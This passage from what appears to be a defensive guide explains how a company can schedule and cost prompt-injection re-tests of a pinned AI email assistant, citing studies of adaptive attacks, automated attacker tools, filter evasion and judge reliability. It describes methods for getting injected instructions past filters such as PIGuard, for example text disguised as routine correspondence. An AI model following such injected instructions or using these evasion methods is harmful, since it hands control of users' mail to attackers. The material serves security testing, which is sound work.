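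This is real ageing, because the detector stayed the same and the researchers did not increase their effort over time. But 0.6 percentage points a month would be a poor estimate for the email assistant. A detector trained on only a month of attacks is likely to recognise a narrow range of them. The data come from 2023, when jailbreaking was new and people shared their discoveries on public websites. Some of the timing is also simulated, since the researchers used votes on one such website to estimate how often people would have used each jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets past a detector may still fail against the model behind it.

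The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. Whether they do matters more than how much time has passed. PromptGuard, a ready-made filter, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in this collection when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to PromptGuard, more than 90% succeeded. The two studies used different attacks and possibly different versions of the filter, but the gap is so large that adaptation is very likely the main reason.

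The drift was gradual enough that Piet and colleagues could correct for it by retraining their detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. They warn that the method fails against completely novel attacks, because the detector mislabels them and then trains on those wrong labels. A company's test results could therefore lose accuracy slowly for months and then become badly outdated when somebody publishes a new kind of attack.

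### Why benchmarks get new editions

Benchmark makers assume that a fixed set of attacks will become outdated. In March 2026, Dziemian announced that Gray Swan planned to update its competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Updates have since been more frequent, and Reflection lists editions in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August 2026. CAISI also says that security tests must keep evolving, because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to their targets.

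This timetable may not suit the company's pinned assistant. Benchmarks go out of date partly because developers release new models that resist the known attacks, so a benchmark made up of those attacks stops distinguishing between the best models. In Reflection's tests with a fixed attack, the attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it succeeded against Kimi K3 in no more than 0.2% of attempts on either benchmark. A pinned assistant gains no such resistance, and its test result goes out of date because attackers learn better methods.

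Successive editions also cannot show how quickly an unchanged system becomes easier to attack, since Gray Swan planned to change both the scenarios and the models each time. With fairly little extra work, the organisers could measure this within about a year by keeping one pinned model and a few scenarios in every edition and recording how much effort participants put into them.

### Separating new attacks from missed ones

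Until someone directly measures how quickly test results age, the company can at least avoid mistaking gaps in its baseline test for ageing. Suppose a full test one year after the baseline finds five classes of attack that work on the email assistant (the figures in this example are invented). The testers look up when each class became public. Three were public before the baseline test, which missed them, and two appeared during the year. Only those two count towards the arrival rate, the expected number of relevant attacks that become known per year. Counting all five would make the threat appear to change two and a half times as fast as it did.

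The distinction also affects how the company should spend its money. At the invented loss of $10,000 a month each, the three missed attacks have cost $360,000 over the year. More frequent re-tests would have found them sooner, but a second $8,000 test straight after the first might have found them before they did much damage. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, since an attacker may have known a technique before it became public. An old technique may also have become practical only with a newer attacker model, in which case the company should date the attack from when a competent tester could first have used it.

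A second test can also measure how much the baseline test missed. The company could hire another team to repeat the full test within a week, without seeing the first team's results. Very little will have become public in that time, so almost anything new the second team finds is something the first team missed. If the second team finds five working classes of attack and the first team had found three of those five (again invented figures), a single test detects roughly 60% of the working classes. The true share is probably lower, since both teams will tend to find the easy attacks and miss the difficult ones. The interval calculation needs an estimate of this kind to allow for attacks that tests miss.

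## Deciding which newly published attacks matter

To estimate how many relevant attacks become known each year, the company has to decide which published attacks are relevant to its assistant, and most will not be. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets from his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, by sending it email. Willison (2026) reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1 in 2,000. A technique published next month could still succeed much more often, so the company can't ignore new attacks.

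An organization also lacks the resources to run every newly published attack. In the running example (all figures invented), an employee screens 480 papers and disclosures a year, about nine a week. Screening leaves 24 attacks to run against the assistant, and two of those work.

### Six questions for each attack

The employee asks six questions in order, starting with the one that can end the screening.

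| Question | What the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Can the attack reach an input that this system reads? | If not, the screening ends here |
| Does the attacker need the model's weights, or only queries? | An attack that needs weights is less urgent if the company's model is closed |
| Did the researchers show it on this model or a similar one? | If so, it moves up the list |
| Is it a new technique or a rewording? | A rewording joins an existing entry on the company's list of techniques |
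| Is working code public? | If so, it moves up the list, because more people can use it |
| Do real attackers use it? | If so, it goes to the top of the list |

The email assistant reads mail, attachments and calendar invitations. An attack that requires editing the descriptions of the assistant's tools can't reach it unless someone compromises a supplier. But the employee should ask whether the hostile text could arrive by email, even if the researchers put it somewhere else. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition with 1,433 winning attacks, many of which didn't depend on the type of application. For example, the same kind of persuasion got a false executive approval past an expenses agent and inflated an order placed by a supply agent.

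The question about weights matters because some attacks use them to calculate which changes to the text would make the model more likely to obey injected instructions. An outside attacker can't do this to a closed model, although an attack developed on an open model may transfer to it. If the company runs a model with openly published weights, anyone can download them, so the company can't rule out any attack on this basis.

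The employee should record why they rejected each attack. If the company later lets the assistant open links, attacks that depend on web pages will become relevant, and the employee can use the record to find them.

### Applying the questions to three papers

Three papers cover different classes of automated attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise hostile text according to how often earlier versions succeeded. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks so that it produces more like them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts two existing methods to agents. One calculates changes to the attack text from the model's weights, and the other tries branching variations using only queries.

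| Question | Ma and colleagues | *PISmith* | *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach the assistant? | Yes, in messages or documents | Yes, in text the model reads | Yes, in text the agent reads |
| Access | Queries and a count of successes | Queries, but a great many during training | Weights for one method, queries for the other |
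| Models | Small models from several developers and one larger one | Includes Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection | Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 |
| New technique? | The search method is familiar, but some disguises may be new to the company | Varies, with much repetition | No, both methods are older |
| Working code | Public, with a library of ready-made attacks | Two other research teams have run the method | Both underlying methods were already published |
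| Decision | Run it | Run one or two examples of each technique | Check that the baseline test used a query-only search |

Ma and colleagues report that the query-only search in the third paper performed better than the weight-based method. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore give less protection than the second question suggests. The company shouldn't count this paper as a new arrival, because competent testers could have used both methods before the baseline test.

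Training an attacker model takes far more attempts than a stranger could email without being noticed. Ma and colleagues followed the published training schedule for PISmith, which went through 280 combinations of user request and attacker goal ten times, with 16 attempts at each combination every time, or about 45,000 attempts in total. Irarrázaval's challenge drew only 6,000 attempts, and Google still suspended an account because of the volume of incoming mail. A careful attacker would train against a private copy of a similar assistant and email only the best attacks to the company.

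### What attackers with few resources can do

The attacker in AutoDojo has much less to work with. It doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user has asked for, and it learns only how many times each version of the hostile text succeeded. A language model uses the scores of earlier versions to write a new one. The researchers allowed six new versions per target and tried each on every user request that led the agent to the same material, so testing six versions took more than six runs.

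This was enough to beat PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences it classifies as injected instructions. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0% with AgentDojo's stored attack to 28.0%. Two versions per target were almost as effective, at 26.0%, and twelve reached only 30.8%. Replacing the model that wrote the attacks with DeepSeek-v4-Flash lowered the rate to 26.2%. The rate fell to 23.4% when the attacker also received the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure, because the attacker then concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that steered the agent less effectively. The company therefore can't rely on keeping its filter secret to stop attackers.

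Better models resisted more of these attacks. With the same filter, the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The employee should look for results on models like the company's own before reacting to a headline figure of 28%.

The user's request also made a large difference. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases, 13 of them successes, across four user tasks. But the stored attack followed the same pattern without any defence, succeeding in 43.3% of fully specified cases and 87.5% of open-ended ones. On a second benchmark, the pattern appeared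 in two of three groups of tasks. Telling the email assistant to "deal with this morning's mail" is an open-ended request, and an attack disguised as ordinary business correspondence doesn't need a sentence that looks like an instruction.

Defences that restrict what the agent can do worked better. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every kind of request on AgentDojo. DRIFT also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed by 18 percentage points, whereas the other two reduced it by at most seven points on any model. Progent did much worse on the second benchmark, where both models completed less than 7% of ordinary tasks with it in place. ROPE's results need independent confirmation because some of the researchers who reported them also developed ROPE.

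The study left out AgentDojo's office tasks, the closest match to the company's email assistant, because in early trials the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. The company can fill this gap fairly easily by using the public code to run the same search against its own assistant.

### Many successful prompts, few techniques

A large collection of successful prompts may represent only a few techniques, as with the 63 near-copies in Gray Swan's competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, with more than 60,000 successes. The number of successes doesn't show how many different weaknesses the participants found.

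Repetition can also make a collection of attacks less useful to defenders, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found when it compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The study then trained a copy of the model on each collection to resist attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

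They did this with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of correct behaviour), and repeated everything on a second model, Llama-8B. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
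| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (25.0%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is larger than two tasks. On Llama-8B, the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those rows are poor evidence about the effect of collection size. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The results support the claim that more attacks need not produce a better defence, but they are much weaker evidence that a larger collection usually produces a worse one.

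The researchers think both tools kept reusing a few techniques. Each tool has a feature meant to encourage variety, but that feature responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They grouped the descriptions into techniques and scored how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, gets an extra reward for successful attacks that use unfamiliar techniques and reached about 0.60. A language model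 assigned these scores, and Help Net Security notes that the researchers have not checked them against human judgment. The researchers also do not claim that repetition fully explains the difference between the defences.

The company can keep a similar list by hand. Each entry describes one way to redirect the model, for example with a false claim that the user's task is finished or by presenting the attacker's goal as a routine work item. Attacks that redirect the model in the same way share an entry, even if they have no words in common.

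A rewording can still matter because it may get past a filter that stopped the original, so the company should run one or two rewordings of each technique. It should count a successful rewording as a newly relevant attack only if every earlier version of the technique had failed against the assistant.

Software that groups attacks by similar wording will overestimate the number of techniques. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) sorted 271,378 distinct attack texts from an online game into 121,226 families of near-copies. A looser definition of similarity gave 98,695 families, and a stricter one gave 163,976. A research assistant compared 30 pairs that the main definition separated but the looser one joined, and judged that 73% used the same technique.

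Counting papers has similar problems. One paper may describe several techniques, while another may only test old ones. If twice as many researchers publish variations on a known attack, the number of papers doubles, but the danger to the assistant may hardly change.

### Attackers copy what has worked

Public code matters because attackers can copy a working attack without understanding it. Tensor Trust, the game that Chen and colleagues studied, provides unusually detailed evidence of copying. Each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, and tries to break into other players' accounts by sending text to those accounts' models. Players can read every attack on their own account and see whether it succeeded.

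The researchers analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. For each attack a player received, they picked up to five comparison attacks that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but that had never reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.03% of the comparison attacks. The first day accounted for 81% of the reuse over two weeks.

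Players generally could not read the comparison attacks, which makes the size of this gap less surprising. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones is a better guide to what people choose to copy, because players could read both. They reused only 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them. They also reused only 1.0% of near-misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but kept writing, so the game counted the attack as a failure.

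Texts that players had received before first using them worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that nobody had used before. The received texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successes. However, only six of the 3,244 players who attacked others used a received text in their first attack, so copying rarely turned people into attackers. If real attackers behave similarly, public code will mostly make existing attackers more effective.

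That assumption is doubtful, because the study covers a game played for virtual money by people interested in AI. The models date from 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded the account in 78% of attacks on other players. Players sent text straight to the model, whereas someone attacking the email assistant has to hide instructions in material the assistant reads. The records also don't show whether players opened the attacks they received, and the attacks weren't randomly assigned. The 10.0% figure therefore can't be used to predict how many criminals would copy a published attack. The results do justify prioritizing attacks that have public code and a demonstrated success.

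### Evidence of criminal use

Evidence that criminals use prompt injection is growing but still thin. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known patterns of indirect prompt injection, and Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the findings. Many of the matches were harmless examples in research papers and security articles. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who did not use the advanced methods in recent research.

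A search for known patterns tends to miss new techniques, and this one covered public web pages rather than private mailboxes. The security company Proofpoint has evidence more relevant to the email assistant. It found tools for indirect prompt injection on sale in criminal forums. They cost $150 a month and hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The assistant reads three of those four. Proofpoint describes the methods as still experimental, and an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint's example of actual use is a scam web page with hidden text meant to get AI advertising reviewers to approve the page.

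None of these reports links criminals to the three attack methods screened above. Security companies can report an attack only after somebody has used it and been noticed, so an attack should stay on the list even without evidence of use. Attacks with such evidence should move to the top.

### Estimating the arrival rate

The company in the invented example can make a first estimate of the arrival rate, two a year, and should base it on the two attacks that worked rather than on the 480 papers. If the number of papers doubles next year, the company has no reason to expect four working attacks until it has checked the extra papers for new techniques.

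One year's count is weak evidence of the true rate because chance has a large effect on small numbers. If attacks arrive independently at a steady average rate, yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. Exactly two attacks would then arrive in 18% of years if the true rate were one a year, and in 15% of years if it were four. A count of two therefore does little to distinguish between those rates.

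A gamma-Poisson model turns this uncertainty into a range. It describes what the company believes about the rate with two numbers, which work like a count of attacks and the years spent observing them. Suppose the company guessed before its first year that about two relevant attacks would arrive annually, but had little confidence in the guess. It could treat the guess as equivalent to seeing one attack in half a year. After each year of screening, it adds the new attacks to the first number and the time to the second:

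estimated rate = (1 + attacks found) / (0.5 + years observed)

With two attacks in the first year, the estimate is 3/1.5, or two a year. The table shows how other results would change it. All the figures are invented. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the model and the initial guess are reasonable.

| Evidence | Estimated attacks per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess only | 2.0 | 0.05 to 7.4 |
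| One year, no working attacks | 0.7 | 0.02 to 2.5 |
| One year, two working attacks | 2.0 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| One year, five working attacks | 4.0 | 1.5 to 7.8 |
| Five years, ten working attacks | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.3 |

In Excel, GAMMA.INV(0.025, 3, 1/1.5) gives the lower end of the range for two attacks in one year, and replacing 0.025 with 0.975 gives the upper end.

After a year of screening, the upper end of the estimated range for the rate of working attacks is about twelve times the lower end. After five years, it would still be three times the lower end. A first year with no working attacks would be encouraging, but the rate could still be above two a year.

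The count may also be too low because testers can fail to make a published attack work on the assistant when a more skilled attacker would succeed. If the company thinks its testers would get 80% of the relevant attacks to work (an invented figure), it should count the year as 0.8 years of observation. The estimate then rises to 3/1.3, or about 2.3 a year.

The screening can miss relevant attacks. The company could test the attacks in a random sample of the 456 papers it rejected, but a small sample gives little reassurance. If it tested 20 papers and no attack worked, as many as 14% of the rejected papers, or more than 60, could plausibly still contain a working attack. It would learn more by concentrating on the doubtful rejections, such as attacks the employee dismissed as rewordings, than by including attacks that clearly can't reach the assistant.

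The arrival rate may also change. New techniques tend to inspire variations, so papers arrive in bursts. Counting each technique once reduces this problem. Better attacker models could also raise the rate for years. The company can give old evidence less weight by multiplying both numbers in the model by, say, 0.7 before adding each new year's results. The estimate then responds faster to change, but its range stays wide however long the company collects data. The company should therefore calculate its re-test interval using rates of 0.4 and 4.8 attacks a year as well as two.

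## What a re-test should contain and what it costs

Screening only narrows down which attacks to try on the email assistant. To find attacks that work, the company can use four kinds of test, which differ greatly in what they can reveal about an unchanged system.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it can reveal on an unchanged system | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the fixed attack set | Almost nothing about new threats | Every attack that became known since the set was written |
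| Adding newly published attacks | Whether those attacks work on this assistant | Whether someone who adapted them would succeed |
| Running an automated adaptive attacker | Weaknesses specific to this assistant that nobody has published | Techniques the tool doesn't try |
| Hiring human testers | Weaknesses that depend on knowing the business, or on an idea the tool lacks | Anything the testers didn't think of in the time they had |

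The company should run the replay first because it is cheap and may show that the system has changed. If it has, the company should find out why before paying for the rest of the re-test.

The company can take some of its scenarios from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-to-run version of the framework that CAISI used. Its set of email, calendar and file tasks has 40 user requests and 14 attacker goals, which make 560 combinations. *AgentDojo* comes with only one attack, and the stronger ones that CAISI and AISI developed are not public, but the company can put newer attacks into the same scenarios.

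A published attack usually needs some rewriting, because the researchers aimed it at different tools and goals. If the rewritten version fails, the company has learned only that this version fails. An automated adaptive attacker tries more versions by revising its attempts. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes such a tool. An attacker model writes hostile text for each of 132 sub-techniques in a published taxonomy and tries it on the agent. It then rewrites the failures, using comments from a second model that has read what the agent did. The tool doesn't need access to the target's weights.

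Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded at least once with more than 90% of the taxonomy's techniques, while no competing tool exceeded 65%. This comparison favours AutoPI because it works through the same taxonomy that the researchers used to measure variety. But variety is the right thing to measure for a company that counts relevant attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another tool, ASPIRE. A search that kept refining what had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept trying new approaches succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

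Adaptive tools need several attempts to be useful. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran automated attackers on 21 scenarios and found success rates of 0% to 1% when they counted only the attacker's first message. The company should therefore give the tool the same number of attempts per scenario in every round and record that number with the result.

Keeping the same attacker model makes rounds comparable, but real attackers will have moved on to better models. The company can use a current attacker model for the main search and also run the old one on a few scenarios. If the old model does no better than before and the new one does much better, attackers' tools have probably improved while the assistant stayed the same.

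Human testers still find attacks that automated tools miss. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that had stopped nearly all stored attacks. A tester who knows how the invented company approves invoices can write an email that its staff would find ordinary. However, testers vary in skill, so a rise in successful attacks may only mean that the company hired a better tester. The company should use human testing to find weaknesses, not to measure how often attacks succeed.

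### Why old and new attacks need separate scores

A single success rate for the whole round can hide what the company wants to know. In this invented example, the 200 stored emails in the fixed attack set come from five attacks, each written for 40 scenarios. The September round adds 15 newly published attacks in the same scenarios. Two of the new attacks work, each in 15 of the 40 scenarios.

| Attacks | Emails | Successes | Attack success rate |
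|---|---|---|---|
| January: 5 stored attacks | 200 | 14 | 7.0% |
| September: the same 5 attacks | 200 | 14 | 7.0% |
| September: 15 new attacks | 600 | 30 | 5.0% |
| September: all 20 combined | 800 | 44 | 5.5% |

The combined rate fell from 7.0% to 5.5% because most of the new attacks failed. The drop does not mean the assistant has become safer, since attackers have gained two working attacks. The company should compare the stored attacks only with their own earlier results, and list the new ones separately, showing which worked and how often.

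*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things, which is as invalid as comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. One common difference is the number of attempts. A rate that counts the best of 25 attempts can't be compared with a rate for single attempts.

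After the September round, testers should add the 15 new attacks to the stored ones as a separate, dated batch. In the next round, they can replay both batches and compare each batch's results with its earlier ones.

### Keeping the judge the same

A re-test has to check whether each attempt succeeded. For most of the email assistant's failures, ordinary code can do this by inspecting the test mailbox. Inspect Evals scores its tests this way because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

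Even when code scores the test, results can depend on the software that runs it. AgentDojo's public leaderboard lists a 47.7% success rate for one attack on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Inspect Evals measured 31.4% for the same attack and model. The two may have used somewhat different tasks, a common reason for mismatched results. The company should save the test software along with the attacks.

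Some failures take judgement to identify, such as a summary that misleads the user without leaving out any particular fact. Testers usually use a language model as the judge, and the choice of model can greatly change the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses to a jailbreak. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while human labellers put it at 4.6%. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 did. That 3.3-point gap is larger than the difference between 1% and 3% that the company might hope to detect.

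A judge's accuracy can be misleading. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing methods on 330 labelled responses, 78% of which were failed jailbreaks. One method labelled every response a failure, so it was 78% accurate but found none of the successful jailbreaks. Recall, the share of successful jailbreaks that a judge finds, reveals this problem. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured recall ranging from 6% to 65% across three language models that judged the same responses.

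Judges also wrongly flag some failed attempts as successes, and these errors add up as attempts increase. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts (an invented figure), there is a 22% chance that 25 failed attempts will produce at least one false success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for confirmed and rejected flags, but its other figures are consistent with 22% being confirmed. It suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This corrects for false successes on average, but not for real successes the judge missed.

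The invented company can afford to have a person check every flagged success, as Nasr and colleagues did. This check is useful because, as Selvi (2024) explains in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a model may output a made-up list of secret instructions that looks like a real leak. The person should also read a sample of the attempts that the judge labeled failures, to estimate how many successes it missed.

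The company should keep the judge's model, instructions and cutoff the same between rounds. If the provider retires the judge's model, the company can rescore the old transcripts with the new judge. Suppose the measured success rate was 3.0% in January with the old judge and 5.0% in September with the new one. If rescoring January's transcripts with the new judge gives 4.8%, nearly all of the apparent rise came from the change of judge. Rescoring requires complete transcripts, including every action the assistant took.

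A fixed judge is consistent but may not be accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges became much less reliable when attacks distorted the style of the responses, so a judge that did well on January's attacks may do badly on September's. The person checking the results should therefore label some transcripts from each new attack.

### How many trials a round needs

One confirmed success shows that an attack works, but the company needs statistics to decide what a clean result rules out and whether a success rate has changed.

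If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for small rates it is close to 3/n. So 300 trials without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, which would still let through an attacker who tries often enough. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

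Comparing two rates takes more trials than bounding one. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each round needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 reflects the chosen power and false-alarm level. To tell 1% from 3%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 trials a round. The company would then expect about eight successes in one round and 23 in the other.

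Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,670 trials a round. A widely used benchmark of 520 prompts would detect that difference only 23% of the time, even with a more lenient test that checks for change in only one direction.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a successful attack. If the true success rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result in 520 trials favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single success in those trials also favours the lower rate, but only by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five successes. The argument makes sense for someone estimating a rate, but the company mainly wants to know whether a working attack exists, and one reproducible success proves that it does.

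### Why repeats are not independent trials

Repeating a test catches attacks that work only some of the time, as Selvi demonstrated, but sending one email five times provides much less information than sending five different emails. If the assistant reliably resists a particular email, the last four attempts add almost no information to the first.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. These figures give a success rate per prompt, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per response, because the card doesn't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

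The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of related runs in each group, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The company's re-test tries each of 20 attacks five times in each of 40 scenarios, for a total of 4,000 runs. The table shows how many independent trials these runs are equivalent to under several invented values of ρ.

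| Related runs | Runs per group | ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Not needed | 4,000 | 0.07% |
| Repeats of one attack in one scenario | 5 | 0.8 | 952 | 0.3% |
| All runs of one attack | 200 | 0.1 | 191 | 1.6% |
| All runs of one attack | 200 | 1 | 20 | 14% |

The bounds are approximate, and Kaur recommends a fuller model where grouping matters. Which row applies depends partly on what the company wants to learn. It can use all the runs to estimate how often these 20 attacks work in these 40 scenarios, since it ran each attack 200 times. But if it wants to know how many other attacks of the same general sort would work, its sample is only 20 attacks. A round with no successful attacks provides no information about ρ, so the company would have to estimate ρ from earlier rounds that had some successes.

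The calculation shows that the company can save money by running fewer repeats. For a fixed number of runs, it usually learns more by adding scenarios or attacks. When some attacks succeed, the company can measure the uncertainty in the success rate by drawing whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate many times. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, resamples whole tasks in this way when several attacks share a task.

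An adaptive attack that makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, is one trial by Kaur's count, because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over from the first.

The company also needs to know how good the tool is at finding weaknesses, or a search that finds nothing means little. Kaur recommends testing the tool on a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. For the email assistant, this could be a private copy with its filters switched off, on which testers have already made an attack work. If the tool finds a working attack in six of ten fresh searches (invented figures), one search would find that kind of weakness roughly 60% of the time, and three separate searches would all miss it about 6% of the time. The real assistant is probably harder to attack than the weakened copy, so 60% is likely too high.

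### False alarms over several rounds

Repeated re-tests produce false alarms, just as the weekly checks for silent changes do. At the 5% significance level, four independent comparisons of an unchanged system with its baseline have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and twelve have a 46% chance.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of planned comparisons. With four, each uses a level of 1.25%, and telling 1% from 3% then takes about 1,090 trials a round instead of 765. *PACE* specifies the Holm correction, a less wasteful method for several comparisons made together. The tester ranks the results from least to most compatible with chance, applies the strictest level to the first and progressively looser levels to the rest, and stops at the first result that fails. This suits comparisons within one round, such as those between dated batches of stored attacks,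 but is less suitable for successive rounds, because the company can't wait for next year's results before deciding what to do about this year's.

Comparisons with a single baseline are not fully independent either. If the assistant happened to do unusually well in January, every later round will tend to look worse. A larger baseline test reduces this risk and only has to be run once.

These corrections apply to changes in rates. If a new attack works repeatedly and a person has checked it, the company can act on it without making them.

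### Clean results cover only the attacks in the test

The upper bounds apply only to the mix of attacks the company tried. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of attacks places no limit on the success rate of a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, if no test email contained a calendar invitation, 300 clean trials do not limit the success rate of attacks through invitations.

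More attempts don't necessarily fix this. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single class of technique. The unrestricted attacker had evidently missed some attacks in that class that work. They also note that common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes in the taxonomy.

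The company should record which classes of technique it tried and how many times it tried each. It can then describe a clean round accurately, for example as no successes in 300 independent trials of four named classes, sent by email only. Next year's testers will also know where to start.

### Where the $8,000 goes

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Part of the re-test | Calculation | Cost |
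|---|---|---|
| Stored and newly published attacks | 40 scenarios × 20 attacks × 5 repeats = 4,000 runs at $0.25 | $1,000 |
| Automated adaptive search | Fixed budget for runs, attacker model and judge | $2,000 |
| Staff | 50 hours at $100 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $8,000 |

The staff might spend 10 hours adapting new attacks to the assistant, 20 attacking it by hand, 12 checking successful attacks and the judge, and 8 writing up the results. Each additional published attack requires another 200 runs, which cost $50, plus time to prepare it. Staff time makes up nearly two-thirds of the total cost, so cheaper models would not reduce it by much.

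The price of a run is the easiest figure to get wrong. In *Video2World* (2026), which had coding agents build simulated environments from videos, 1,998 runs cost about $9,700 in model fees, or nearly $5 each. The average was about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra. At $6 a run, the company's 4,000 runs would cost $24,000. That is probably too high, because the coding runs lasted about half an hour on average and summarising a few emails should take far less work. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software-engineering benchmark can cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, depending on the tasks and the model.

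At the cheap end, *Agent Against Agent* (2026) says that 10,000 queries to an agent built on a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100, or upwards of a cent each. A price of $0.25 is therefore plausible for a short email task, but the company should time and price about 50 runs before setting a budget. If runs are expensive, it should cut the repeats first. Running each combination once instead of five times would reduce 4,000 runs to 800 and still include every attack and scenario.

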